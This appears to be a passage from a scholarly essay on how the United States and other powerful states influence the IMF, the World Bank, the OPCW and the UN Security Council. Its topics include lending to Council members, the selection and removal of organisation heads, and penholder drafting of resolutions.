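Aid from UN agencies rose by only 8% on average, too little to distinguish from no change, but by 53% in the busiest years. Most of the increase seemed to come through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence. This suggests that the United States also rewarded Council members through an international organisation.

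### Who wins a seat

The rotating-seat test is weaker than it would be if countries joined the Security Council by lottery. Instead, regional groups nominate candidates, and the General Assembly elects them by a two-thirds majority. Larger regional powers such as Brazil serve more often than countries such as Laos. Comparing each country with itself over time removes this difference, but a government that becomes more ambitious abroad and then wins both a seat and a loan could still bias the result.

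*Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) adds to this doubt by showing that states giving more foreign aid are more likely to win election. Money therefore affects who sits on the Council, and members may also receive money once there. This matters less for the poorest borrowers, which give little aid, than for middle-income countries that both give and borrow.

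*Idiosyncratic Election to the UN Security Council*, a 2008 paper by Dreher and Vreeland cited by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, found that a country's contributions to peacekeeping and the UN budget and its record of past service helped to predict when it joined the Council, while its debts, foreign reserves and past IMF programmes did not. The timing of a country's departure is even less open to doubt than that of its arrival, because the rules fix the date.

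### IMF programmes and World Bank projects

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland studied IMF lending using 7,146 yearly observations of 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary members of the UN Security Council were in an IMF programme 34% of the time, compared with 28% for other countries. The gap was more than ten percentage points among low- and middle-income countries. Comparing each country's years on the Council with its own years off it reduced the overall gap to 4.2 points, which was still unlikely to be due to chance.

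The effect did not appear in rich countries. During the Cold War, it appeared only in countries outside NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. This makes sense if the IMF's main shareholders were buying votes, since NATO members would usually have supported the United States anyway and Warsaw Pact members would not have switched sides for a loan.

Dreher and colleagues found that membership of the UN Security Council had no larger effect on IMF lending in years when the Council was prominent in the news, although Kuziemko and Werker had found a much larger effect on American aid in such years. An IMF loan can take six months or more to negotiate, so it may be a poor way to buy a vote during a sudden crisis. The leading shareholders might instead have the IMF lend early, so that the country already owes them a favour when an important vote comes up. This is plausible, but it makes the theory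 harder to test.

Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009), in *Development aid and international politics*, found a similar pattern at the World Bank using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. UN Security Council members received more World Bank projects than other countries, but not larger loans. The size of IMF loans did not change with Council membership either. Membership seems to help governments get loans more than it increases the size of those loans.

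Even if Council seats caused the whole six-point difference in IMF participation, they would explain little of the Fund's lending. Countries spent only 6.5% of the years in the sample on the Council, so the extra programmes would make up slightly more than 1% of all the years that countries spent borrowing. With ten elected members at a time, a six-point rise means fewer than one additional borrower. An effect of this size is about what Stone's theory of occasional exceptions predicts. The effect of Council seats does not measure American influence as a whole, because Washington has many other reasons to want a government to get a loan.

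### Rewards for votes

The early studies recorded who sat on the UN Security Council but not how they voted. If the United States was paying for votes, members that opposed it should not have benefited. Dreher, Lang and colleagues collected 36,550 votes on 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015, including drafts that failed. They separated temporary members that always voted with the United States in a given year from those that disagreed at least once. One disagreement is meaningful because the Council adopts many resolutions unanimously.

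The table compares years on the Council with years off it, allowing for population, income and differences between countries.

| | All temporary members | Always voted with the US | Disagreed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aid | +18%, uncertain | +42% | No clear change |
| IMF loans | No clear change | +51% | No clear change |
| World Bank loans | +30% | +51% | No clear change |

The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for how often a country agreed with the United States in the General Assembly. Votes on prominent resolutions accounted for most of the pattern. For World Bank loans, however, the gap between loyal and dissenting members could be due to chance.

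The voting data make the case for vote buying much stronger, but they are more open to confounding than the rotating seats, because a government chooses how it votes but not when its term ends. A government moving closer to Washington for its own reasons might vote with the United States and also find it easier to borrow. Dreher and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor of this kind could affect their results.

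The 51% figure for IMF loans is also easy to misread, because it combines the chance of getting a loan with the size of the loan. The researchers included years with no new loan as zeros, added one to every amount and took logarithms. On this scale, a rise from zero to 100 million SDRs counts for more than ten times as much as a rise from 100 million to 150 million. If nine in every hundred loyal members received a loan of 100 million that they would not otherwise have had, the estimated increase would be about 51%, even if no existing loan grew. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that Council membership does not make loans larger.

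### Why use the IMF instead of American aid?

The United States could buy votes directly with its own aid. If it uses an IMF loan instead, it pays only part of the cost but has to share control of the loan with other members. Dreher, Lang and colleagues suggest that it uses international organisations mainly when direct aid would be embarrassing at home. The State Department reports to Congress every year on how countries vote at the UN, and between 1983 and 1990 a law restricted aid for countries that consistently opposed American positions. The president's opponents could easily attack sudden aid to one of these countries, but a World Bank loan is harder to trace to the White House.

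Their results fit this explanation, which they call the "dirty-work" hypothesis. Friendly Council members received more American aid, while less friendly ones received more from the IMF and the World Bank. American aid to Jordan, a close partner, more than doubled when Jordan joined the Council in 2014, but IMF and World Bank lending to it stayed flat. Ecuador had a less friendly government when it served in 1991 and 1992. The United States cut aid to Ecuador, while new World Bank lending to the country rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990 and $173 million in 1991. Ecuador supported the American position on 12 resolutions about Iraq and abstained on two.

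If this is right, studies that look only for favours to America's friends will miss some of its influence over the IMF.

### Fewer conditions and weaker enforcement

Favouritism can also affect the conditions attached to a loan. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland examined 206 letters of intent from 38 countries between 1997 and 2003. In these letters, governments set out the policies they promise the IMF. Members of the UN Security Council had an average of 17 conditions, compared with 21 for other borrowers. The difference was about three conditions after allowing for other influences. The researchers treat the result as preliminary because very few countries in the sample were on the Council.

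A raw count of loan conditions gives a minor reporting requirement the same weight as the sale of a state bank. Stone instead measured how many policy areas a programme covered. As Stone's theory predicts, American influence narrowed this range only for important countries in serious trouble. A simple average across all borrowers could therefore hide a large favour to a few.

Powerful members can also influence how the IMF enforces its loan terms. The Fund pays most loans in instalments and can withhold the next one if the borrower breaks its promises. Stone (2002, 2004) found that the Fund punished violations less severely when the borrower was important to the United States. Steinwand and Stone (2008) reviewed quantitative research on the IMF and found substantial evidence that major shareholders influenced every stage of lending, from who borrowed to how strictly the Fund enforced its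 terms.

### UN votes as a measure of friendship

Most studies that don't use the Council design must measure how close a borrower is to the United States. The most common measure is how often the two vote together in the UN General Assembly. Other studies use American aid, or how much American banks would lose if the borrower defaulted. Banks may also affect policy through Congress. Broz and Hawes, cited by Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, found that members of Congress who received larger contributions from big banks were more likely to support increases in the American contribution to the IMF.

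Each measure captures a different reason for doing a favour. A US military ally might vote against the United States on many UN resolutions, and a small country with little strategic value might usually vote with it. Most General Assembly resolutions are also not binding, so votes on them have little consequence, and the agenda changes from year to year.

Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They compared UN votes with longer-term commitments, namely the treaties a country had joined and the international organisations it belonged to. Their data on new IMF programmes began in 1974 and covered up to 159 countries. They reported separate results for organisations with real powers over their members, such as the WTO and the development banks.

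The table shows the change associated with being one standard deviation further from the United States. The count of conditions gives more weight to more demanding ones.

| Measure of distance | Chance of a new programme | Size of loan | Weighted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | 3 points lower | No clear change | 10 more |
| Treaties | 6 points higher | About 60% larger | 10 more |
| Membership of organisations | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
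| Membership of more powerful organisations | No clear change | No clear change | 26 more |

If the United States generally got its friends easier access to IMF money, greater political distance from the United States should reduce both the chance and the size of a loan. The treaty measure gives the opposite result. The evidence on loan conditions is more consistent, since closeness to the United States is associated with fewer conditions on three of the four measures.

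Treaty membership is also an imperfect measure. It mainly reflects trade and other economic ties, so it may miss a poor country that hosts an American military base. The dirty-work hypothesis could also explain why distant countries sometimes receive more IMF money, though it concerns only Council members. Even so, a finding that reverses when researchers replace one reasonable measure with another is weak support for any general claim that the IMF lends more to America's friends.

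Copelovitch and Powers also found no link between Council membership and the start of a new IMF programme. This conflicts less with the earlier research than it seems to, because they related each year's new programmes to Council membership in the previous year. That design would miss loans that began in the first year of a term, the only year in which Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland had found a clear effect. However, Council members got fewer loan conditions in most of Copelovitch and Powers's tests.

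### American influence or a coalition of shareholders

American preferences are hard to separate from those of the IMF's other large members. Borrowers that voted more often with the United States at the UN also tended to vote more often with Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, the other four of the IMF's five largest shareholders. Between 1983 and 2003, the correlations between the five countries' voting agreement with borrowers ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

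When Copelovitch and Powers replaced distance from the United States with average distance from all five, their results were often as good or better. For example, when distance was measured by UN votes, a borrower one standard deviation further from the five was 4.5 percentage points less likely to start a programme. These results suggest that favouritism may stem from the formal distribution of votes, even if directors never hold a formal vote. The five have held nearly 40% of the votes between them, so they need few allies to approve a loan that they all want.

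The best evidence for informal American power would come from loans on which the five disagreed. Copelovitch and Powers examined cases in which the United States was closer to a borrower than the other four were, and mostly found that this made no difference. In one test, when the other four were closer to the borrower, distance from the United States was associated with smaller loans. This could mean that the United States is better at reducing loans to countries it dislikes than at obtaining loans for its friends, but the result depended on which measure Copelovitch and Powers used.

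Other members have sometimes stopped the United States from getting its way. In 1989 it strongly supported an immediate increase in an IMF loan to Mexico, but the Fund postponed the increase because Britain and Germany opposed it.

The Council studies do not settle the dispute either. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland argue that all the main shareholders can easily agree to keep temporary Council members obliged to them. If so, a loan to a Council member may be a political favour without being an override, because no important member objected to it.

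Copelovitch and Powers offer another explanation that involves no pressure inside the IMF. The United States can help a friendly country before the Fund acts, for example by having its central bank supply dollars. The country's crisis is then milder when it turns to the IMF, so it needs fewer conditions. In the data, this looks the same as American lobbying. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare countries whose finances were equally bad after any outside help, but few available measures are detailed enough.

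Kevin Morrison found that developing countries on the World Bank's board lost their lending advantage after a reform. This is clearer evidence about formal rules, because the rules changed during the period he studied. These countries were not leading states, so their advantage probably owed more to the seat than to power outside the Bank. But Stone notes that Morrison credits the reform itself to informal influence by the leading donors, so both formal and informal power were at work.

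## Choosing and removing the heads of international organisations

Governments can also influence an organisation before anyone proposes a loan, by choosing its head. This matters at the IMF and the World Bank because their heads control which loans reach the boards. Choosing the head lets a government keep out anyone it strongly distrusts, though it does not give the government control over later decisions.

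### The custom at the World Bank and the IMF

The founding articles of the World Bank and the IMF let the executive directors choose the head by a majority of the votes cast. The articles exclude serving governors and directors but do not mention nationality. Yet the United States has put forward every World Bank president, and every IMF managing director has been European. Officials had talked of other candidates before the IMF gave Michel Camdessus a third term in 1996, but none came forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IMF Names Camdessus Director for 3rd Term*.

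By custom, the United States and the European governments support each other's candidates. Neither side could impose a candidate alone, but together they hold close to half the votes in each institution and need only a few allies, such as Japan, for a majority. They use formal power when they vote together, but an informal understanding settles the result before the directors meet.

Under the bargain, Europe can choose only candidates whom Washington accepts. In 2000, European governments backed Caio Koch-Weser, a German finance official, but the Clinton administration opposed him and Germany had to offer Horst Köhler instead. In 2019, the members changed the Fund's written rules to fit this unwritten bargain. Europe's candidate, Kristalina Georgieva, was 66, and the Fund could not appoint anyone aged 65 or over, so its governors abolished the age limit.

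### The 2012 contest

In 2011 the World Bank's directors adopted a selection procedure meant to be open and based on merit. The first real contest followed a year later. The United States nominated Jim Yong Kim, an American doctor who had worked on public health in poor countries and was president of Dartmouth College. His two opponents, who both knew far more about economic policy than he did, were Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Nigeria's finance minister and a former senior manager at the Bank, and José Antonio Ocampo, a former finance minister of Colombia.

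Ocampo withdrew in Okonjo-Iweala's favour a few days before the decision, complaining that the process had become political. On 16 April 2012 the directors chose Kim. The Bank usually prefers to announce a consensus, but this time it acknowledged that the candidates had received support from different members.

Russia and Mexico joined Europe and Japan in supporting Kim, so the developing and middle-income countries did not vote as a bloc. The open procedure may have affected whom President Obama nominated, since Kim's background was more likely to appeal to poor countries than a banker's. It did not lead to regular competition, as nobody stood against the American candidate in 2016, 2019 or 2023.

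### The IMF's second post

The United States also has a customary claim to the IMF's second-highest post, first deputy managing director. Formally, the Managing Director chooses the deputy and the board approves the choice. Americans have held the post since the Fund created it in 1994. They include Stanley Fischer, John Lipsky and David Lipton, the Treasury official whom Robert Rubin sent to Seoul in 1997.

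Gita Gopinath, an academic who had been the Fund's chief economist, left the deputy post in August 2025. Georgieva chose Dan Katz, chief of staff to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to replace her from October. Appointing someone straight from the Treasury makes it easier for Washington to reach IMF staff while they are still preparing a decision. But an American deputy doesn't always follow the Treasury's lead. Fischer, for example, pressed Mexico to borrow from the Fund in December 1994, before the Treasury wanted it to.

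### How the UN chooses a Secretary-General

Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". The Council has never recommended more than one person, and the Assembly has usually approved the Council's choice without a vote. *Power, Process and Participation* (2026), by the research group Security Council Report, describes how the Assembly extended Trygve Lie's term by three years without a recommendation in 1950, when the Council could not agree.

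A candidate needs nine votes in the Council and no veto. Before any formal vote, members now test support in secret straw polls, which no written rule requires. The practice began in 1981, after 16 inconclusive ballots. China was vetoing Kurt Waldheim, who wanted a third term, and the United States was blocking Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. The Council's president that month, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, persuaded both men to step aside. He then asked the permanent members to mark on blue papers the new candidates they would "discourage", and all fifteen members to mark on white papers those they would "encourage". Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru proved acceptable to everyone.

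In the Security Council's modern straw polls for Secretary-General, each member marks "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion" for each candidate. All members use identical ballots in the early rounds. Once the field has narrowed, the permanent members receive ballots of a different colour, usually red in recent rounds, which show how many of them oppose a candidate but not which ones. In 2016 the Council's president shredded the papers after every round, but the results leaked.

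Gifkins (2021), in *Beyond the Veto*, calls the coloured ballot an institutionalised "informal veto", because it can end a candidacy without a formal vote. The ballot adds little to a permanent member's power to block, since that member could veto the candidate later. It also adds little secrecy, because formal votes on a Secretary-General are secret too. But a red ballot marked "discourage" does not trigger the debate that the General Assembly must in principle hold within ten working days of a formal veto, under a rule it adopted in 2022.

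The early rounds also make agreement easier, because members can change their minds without having taken a public position. Elected members, as well as permanent members, can block a candidate. The Global Observatory's *The Votes That Make a Secretary-General* (2026) points out that seven elected members acting together can stop anyone, since only eight votes would remain.

Regional groups have long claimed that the post of UN Secretary-General should rotate among them, and in 1996 and 2006 the Security Council chose from the region widely thought to be next. In 2016 many governments believed it was Eastern Europe's turn, but the Council chose António Guterres of Portugal. Unlike the World Bank's custom of choosing an American president, rotation has no group of states with the votes and steady interest to enforce it.

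### The deadlock of 2026

Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. The Council held its first straw poll on his successor on 30 July. Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice-president of Costa Rica who heads the UN's trade and development body, received ten favourable votes, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's ambassador to the UN, received nine.

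Goldberg's *It's Now a Three-Way Race for UN Secretary-General* (2026) reported that, in the coloured ballots of 16 October, two permanent members opposed each of the three leading candidates: Grynspan, Rodrigues-Birkett and Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who heads the UN's nuclear agency. Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, withdrew the next day. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) and later reports recount that Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, then entered the race, and the Council went back to identical ballots for two rounds. When the coloured ballots returned on 20 November, all eight candidates faced a possible veto, according to Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026).

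The tenth poll, on 30 November, was also inconclusive. The table shows the leaked results for the four leading candidates, as reported in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among those discouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grynspan | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Nusseibeh | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Rodrigues-Birkett | 8 | 5 | 2 |
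| Grossi | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has more than the nine votes needed and would win if no member had a veto. Nusseibeh has the fewest opponents among the permanent members but is one vote short of nine. By 4 December the Council had still not agreed. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said it might have to make "contingency plans", and some diplomats speculated that one of the UN's under-secretaries-general could act as caretaker. *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (Massoud, 2026) notes that the Charter does not provide for this situation.

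Each permanent member can block a candidate for Secretary-General, but none can get one appointed over the objections of the other four. This power is formal, and in 2026 it has so far produced only deadlock, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States simply picks the Secretary-General.

### Refusing a second term

A government that cannot choose a head may still be able to remove one, most easily when a term ends. In 1996 the sitting UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt, was the only candidate for the post, but he received a veto, apparently from the United States, and withdrew. A permanent member widely believed to be France then held out against Kofi Annan of Ghana, whom Washington favoured, until the eighth round of polling. Security Council Report's general understanding is that France gave way after being promised a senior UN post.

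The need for reappointment can also affect how a Secretary-General behaves in the first term. Ban Ki-moon, who served two terms, told the Council in December 2025 that the present system left office-holders "overly dependent" on the permanent members. He recommended a single seven-year term. Earlier that year, the permanent members had apparently rejected proposals to change the term.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

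Removing a head mid-term is much harder to justify, because a fixed term is supposed to protect the holder from this kind of pressure. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites and checks that countries destroy their stockpiles. In May 2000 its members reappointed him by acclamation, with American support, for a term until May 2005.

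In January 2002 the United States began trying to remove José Bustani as head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger 2002) reports that it complained of financial mismanagement and of his treatment of his Australian deputy, and objected that he had offered OPCW inspectors for work in Iraq that was the responsibility of UN agencies. Bustani replied that the United States had imposed an inadequate budget and wanted "somebody more obedient". He had also been encouraging Iraq to join the OPCW, and believed this was the real reason the United States wanted to remove him, since Iraqi membership might have complicated American plans for war.

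Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea joined the United States in quietly asking Brazil to arrange his departure. When that failed, the United States asked the 41-member Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in him. Seventeen members voted in favour, 5 voted against and 18 abstained, leaving the motion well short of the required two thirds of all members.

The American government had a more powerful means of persuasion, because it paid 22% of the OPCW's budget. In *Informal report of Monday's meeting*, Mills (2002) circulated a summary of what the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told American staff on 18 March. Mahley reportedly said that the United States would stop all funding if Bustani stayed, and that it was prepared to "bring the Organization down". The European Union had already asked Bustani to resign for the organisation's sake. The summary is informal, but an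 OPCW official also told Brugger of implicit threats to withhold American dues.

The United States then obtained a special session of the full membership, which voted on 22 April 2002 to dismiss Bustani immediately, by 48 votes to 7 with 43 abstentions. This met the usual two-thirds requirement because abstentions did not count. But the 48 were only a third of the 145 member states, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) observes.

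Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision that no tribunal could review. The tribunal disagreed and set the decision aside in *Judgment No. 2232* of July 2003. It held that letting member states dismiss a head at will would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body, which Bustani had not had.

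The judges awarded Bustani his pay up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and someone else already had it. The OPCW had to pay, so the ruling cost the United States very little. The judges did not decide whether the American threat was an abuse, because they had already found the dismissal unlawful and did not need to examine his other arguments.

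The case is among the best evidence of an override. The United States wanted the dismissal, the ordinary body had declined to support it, and the treaty contained no procedure for removing a director-general. It is unclear whether other members opposed the dismissal. Some shared the American complaints, and Trevor Findlay, who ran an independent arms-control centre in London, thought that Bustani's management left "a lot to be desired". But the 43 abstentions suggest considerable unease. The Sun Journal reported that the session's Swiss chairman, Heinrich Reimann, later called the removal an "unfortunate precedent".

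### Whether the head changes policy

Bustani's reappointment in 2000 shows that a government can back a candidate and soon regret it. IMF heads have also disappointed the Europeans who put them forward. Camdessus, a Frenchman, angered several European governments with the Mexican loan in 1995. He also campaigned for the Fund to create more special drawing rights, its reserve asset, although Germany feared inflation and the United States saw little need. The board still reappointed him unanimously. Under Christine Lagarde, also French, the Fund refused to join the third Greek rescue in 2015. Dominique Strauss-Kahn went along with European governments over Greece in 2010, but he had his own reasons for wanting the Fund involved.

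The World Bank's change of policy on nuclear power is a useful comparison because Americans led the Bank both before and after it. The Bank had financed only one nuclear plant, in Italy in 1959, and Kim said in 2013 that it did not support nuclear energy. In June 2025, under Ajay Banga, the board agreed to end the ban.

Banga had argued for the change, so he probably had some influence. But President Biden had nominated him in 2023, and the strongest pressure for it came from the Trump administration. Germany, which had long opposed nuclear loans, also had a new government that was less hostile to them. The views of the Bank's shareholders explain the timing better than the choice of Bank president does. Washington also wanted the Bank to finance more natural gas, but at the same meeting the directors did not agree to support gas extraction.

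## Who drafts Security Council resolutions

The members of the UN Security Council write its resolutions themselves, whereas IMF staff write the papers that the Fund's Executive Board discusses. France, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the P3, draft most of the resolutions. On each subject, such as the conflict in Yemen, one member usually drafts the texts and leads the negotiations on them. Diplomats call this member the penholder, a role the UN Charter does not mention.

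### Charter rights and later habits

The Charter gives permanent members only two advantages over elected ones, the veto and a seat that does not expire. Otherwise the members are formally equal. Any of them can submit a draft, and they take turns as the Council's president for a month.

Gifkins argues that the permanent members have used their permanent seats and vetoes to acquire other advantages. They draft most resolutions, largely decide which subjects the Council takes up, and get passages removed by threatening a veto. Long service also helps, because their delegations know the precedents and procedures better than newcomers do. But China and Russia have the same Charter rights as France, the United Kingdom and the United States and have rarely been penholders, the members that lead drafting on a subject, so those rights cannot fully explain who drafts resolutions.

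In the early 1990s, whichever member took the initiative usually wrote the draft, and the Council's president led negotiations among all the members. French, British and American diplomats began competing to circulate a text first, because its author would chair the talks. *Backgrounder on the “penholder” practice for drafting outcome documents* (Sievers and Daws, 2023) traces the present system partly to this rivalry. In 2001, for example, France and the United Kingdom each drafted a resolution on the oil-for-food programme for Iraq, and the British text prevailed.

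Over the following years the P3 divided most conflicts among themselves. France and the United Kingdom lead on many of their former colonies, and the United States on countries that matter to its foreign policy, such as Haiti. Nobody appointed them to these roles; when Yemen came before the Council in 2011, for example, the United Kingdom designated itself penholder.

### Renewing a mission's mandate

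A UN peacekeeping mission can continue only if the Council renews its mandate before it expires. Renewals of missions and sanctions make up most of the Council's resolutions. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) sets out how a diligent penholder might handle one:

1. The penholder consults the other permanent members and, on African subjects, the Council's three African members. It may show them an early text.
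2. It sounds out the other elected members one by one. It also consults the host government, the countries that supply troops, and UN officials.
3. It emails a "zero draft" to all fifteen members, whose diplomats then go through the text line by line, usually at the penholder's offices.
4. It sets a deadline for comments, revises the draft and begins a silence procedure, in which the text counts as agreed unless a member objects in time.
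5. If a member breaks the silence, the penholder looks for a compromise with it in private.
6. The penholder puts the final text "in blue", and the Council usually votes within 24 hours.

The process typically takes two to three weeks from the zero draft to the vote.

Elected members lose most of their influence before they see the first draft. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*, the P3 (France, the United Kingdom and the United States) usually agree on a text among themselves and then negotiate it with China and Russia. They send it to the elected members close to the vote and often discourage amendments. An elected member that wants a change must therefore reopen an agreement among all five veto-holding states. Some elected members have complained to researchers that they are a "rubber stamp".

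The penholder also controls the timetable. A long negotiation gives other members time to raise awkward issues, so a penholder may prefer a short one. A mandate's expiry date adds pressure to agree, because a member that holds out risks leaving the mission without legal authority. The Council can extend a mandate briefly to allow more talks, as it did for its Afghanistan mission in March 2026, but it faces the same argument again within months.

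Changes in how resolutions are negotiated have also put small delegations at a disadvantage, according to research by Colin Keating cited in Helou and Hosli's *Dynamics of Co-Sponsorship across Member Categories in the United Nations Security Council* (2026). Ambassadors used to negotiate most texts themselves, so a small country could make up for a lack of staff with one experienced ambassador. Now junior and mid-level diplomats do much of the work first, and a small delegation cannot attend every meeting.

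Writing the first draft also limits what the other members discuss. Gifkins points out that drafters can offer a choice between two versions when the others would prefer a third. A former German ambassador to the UN said that whoever presents the text early "more or less determines the game".

Seven elected members acting together can still block a resolution, so penholders cannot override them. The practice also benefits states other than the leading one. France and the United Kingdom are much weaker than the United States, but each is penholder on ten or more subjects, which probably gives them more influence than their resources alone would.

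### Three quarters of the subjects

The P3's share of the Council's subjects has hardly changed in more than a decade. In the table, the figures for 2013 and 2026 come from Security Council Report, and those for 2019 come from Gifkins. The 2023 figures combine two counts in The Global Observatory's *Sharing the Pen in the UN Security Council*. The 2024 figures come from evidence to the British Parliament's Foreign Affairs Committee inquiry, *The write to protect* (2025).

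| Year | Subjects led or co-led by the P3 | Subjects counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Over 30 | Over 40 | About three quarters |
| 2019 | 30 | 39 | 77% |
| 2023 | 33 | 45 | 73% |
| 2024 | 31 | 41 | 76% |
| 2026 | 34 | 45 | 76% |

These sources do not all define a subject the same way, so small differences between years mean little. The P3 lead more often on individual countries than on general themes. In 2023 they were sole penholders on 22 of 33 country files, including 11 of the 12 with peacekeeping missions, and shared the role on four more. They led on 7 of 12 general themes, where elected members find it easier to contribute because the work requires less continuity.

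The P3's share is larger when measured by resolutions instead of subjects. Security Council Report lists the penholders for all 44 resolutions the Council adopted in 2025. The P3 drafted 37 of them: 28 alone, seven with an elected member and two with Russia. Of the 28, the United Kingdom and the United States drafted 11 each and France drafted six. Elected members drafted only four without a permanent member, and only one of those concerned a particular country, Bosnia and Herzegovina. China and Denmark led negotiations on one more. The remaining two, on elections to the International Court of Justice, had no penholder.

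Sponsorship records also suggest that elected members now do less of the drafting. Helou and Hosli examined 875 drafts that members submitted between 2009 and 2023. The share with at least one elected member as a sponsor rose from 55% in 2009 to 82% in 2013, then fell to 31% in 2023. Helou and Hosli think that penholding contributed to the fall. It is unlikely to be the only cause, because the P3 had already divided up most subjects by about 2008 and elected members' sponsorship was still high in 2014. Sponsorship is also an imperfect measure of drafting, since a government can sponsor a text that another wrote.

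The right to submit a rival draft has been of little use to members that cannot gather the votes. In the same period, Russia submitted 21 drafts alone and none passed, because each was vetoed by the United States or received fewer than nine votes.

### Keeping subjects off the agenda

The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to add a subject to the agenda. Nine members can therefore put a conflict on the agenda even if all five permanent members object. In practice, Gifkins notes, they seldom do so if even one permanent member objects. Through late 2003 and early 2004, the United States and the United Kingdom resisted bringing the violence in Darfur, in western Sudan, before the Council because they feared disrupting separate peace talks between Sudan's government and the south of the country. Their reason was serious and not necessarily selfish, but the delay shows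 how much two members could affect what the Council discussed.

Penholders can also keep the Council from acting on a subject already on its agenda. Other members tend to wait for the penholder to call a meeting or propose a text. If the penholder is unwilling, or busy with another crisis, the Council may do nothing.

The formal rule still matters when enough members insist on it. In March 2026, China and Russia opposed a briefing by the committee on sanctions against Iran because they considered the sanctions no longer valid. The Council approved the briefing in a procedural vote, by 11 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. Elected members can also be the first to take up a new subject, as Ireland did in 2021 when the Council began discussing the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region.

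### The informal veto

A permanent member can use its veto without casting it, by telling the drafters that it will block a resolution unless they remove or add something. The drafters usually prefer a weaker text to none. Gifkins also sees this informal veto in the coloured ballots for Secretary-General. Occasionally the threat stops an entire draft, as happened before the Iraq war in 2003, but more often it changes a passage.

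In 2005 a UN commission recommended that the Council refer the atrocities in Darfur to the International Criminal Court. The United States had not joined the court and objected to it prosecuting citizens of non-member countries. American officials threatened to veto the referral, according to Gifkins, and obtained an exemption for people from non-member countries other than Sudan who took part in UN or African Union operations there. The resolution also spared the UN the cost of the referral.

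In the record of the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005), the American representative said that the Council had included the exemption "at our request", and gave the protection of American citizens as one reason for not opposing the resolution. The Philippine representative complained of "potential veto threats". Argentina and Benin voted for the text but regretted the exemption, and Greece would have preferred a resolution without exceptions. Brazil supported the referral but abstained because the text went beyond the limited immunity Brazil had been willing to accept. The resolution passed by 11 votes to none, with Algeria, China and the United States also abstaining.

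The United States clearly wanted the exemption, and several other members did not. However, the United States drew its bargaining power from a right in the Charter, so this was formal power exercised in private rather than an override. It also made a concession by letting the Council refer a case to a court it opposed, when it would have preferred a special tribunal in Africa.

In April 2019 Germany, then an elected member, drafted a resolution on sexual violence in war that urged UN bodies and donors to give survivors timely "sexual and reproductive health" assistance. Earlier resolutions had contained similar language. President Trump's administration regarded the phrase as code for abortion, according to The Japan Times (2019), and threatened a veto until Germany removed it. The French ambassador, François Delattre, called the Council's failure to recognise survivors' right to end a pregnancy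 "intolerable and incomprehensible".

Like the United States, permanent members China and Russia demanded changes. The International Bar Association's *Sexual violence in conflict* recounts that they had circulated an alternative draft without references to the International Criminal Court. They also opposed a proposed working group on sexual violence, which the final resolution left out. They still abstained, and the resolution passed with 13 votes in favour (Fortune, 2019).

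The United States was among the 13 members that voted for the resolution, so the voting record shows it agreeing with Germany, although it had forced Germany to drop part of the text. Studies that measure influence by how governments vote will miss concessions of this kind. The case also shows that drafting a resolution gives an elected member little protection from a determined permanent member.

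### What elected members can bargain with

Drafters usually want more than the nine votes they need, because a unanimous resolution has more authority and governments are more likely to implement it. Of the 1,328 resolutions the Council voted on between 2000 and 2020, 87% received all fifteen votes, according to Gifkins. An elected member can ask for changes in return for making the vote unanimous. After Sudan rejected a peacekeeping force for Darfur in 2006, the drafters particularly wanted the next resolution on the force to be unanimous. Qatar and Indonesia had reservations, and both voted in favour after the drafters accommodated them.

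This source of influence may be shrinking. In 2025 only 61% of resolutions were unanimous, the lowest share since the Cold War, and a drafter that expects a divided vote has less reason to make concessions to win the last few supporters. In February 2025 the United States drafted a resolution calling for a swift end to the war in Ukraine. It did not reaffirm Ukraine's territorial integrity or mention Russia's full-scale invasion. The Council adopted it with ten votes, one more than required, and all five European members other than Russia abstained.

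France and the United Kingdom were among those five, and either could have vetoed the text, but neither has used its veto in recent decades. A veto gives a state much less influence if the other members are confident that the state will not use it.

Support from the region concerned also helps drafters. When the Council authorised force in Libya in 2011, Lebanon acted as a link to the Arab League and suggested the words "no foreign occupation", which helped other members accept the resolution.

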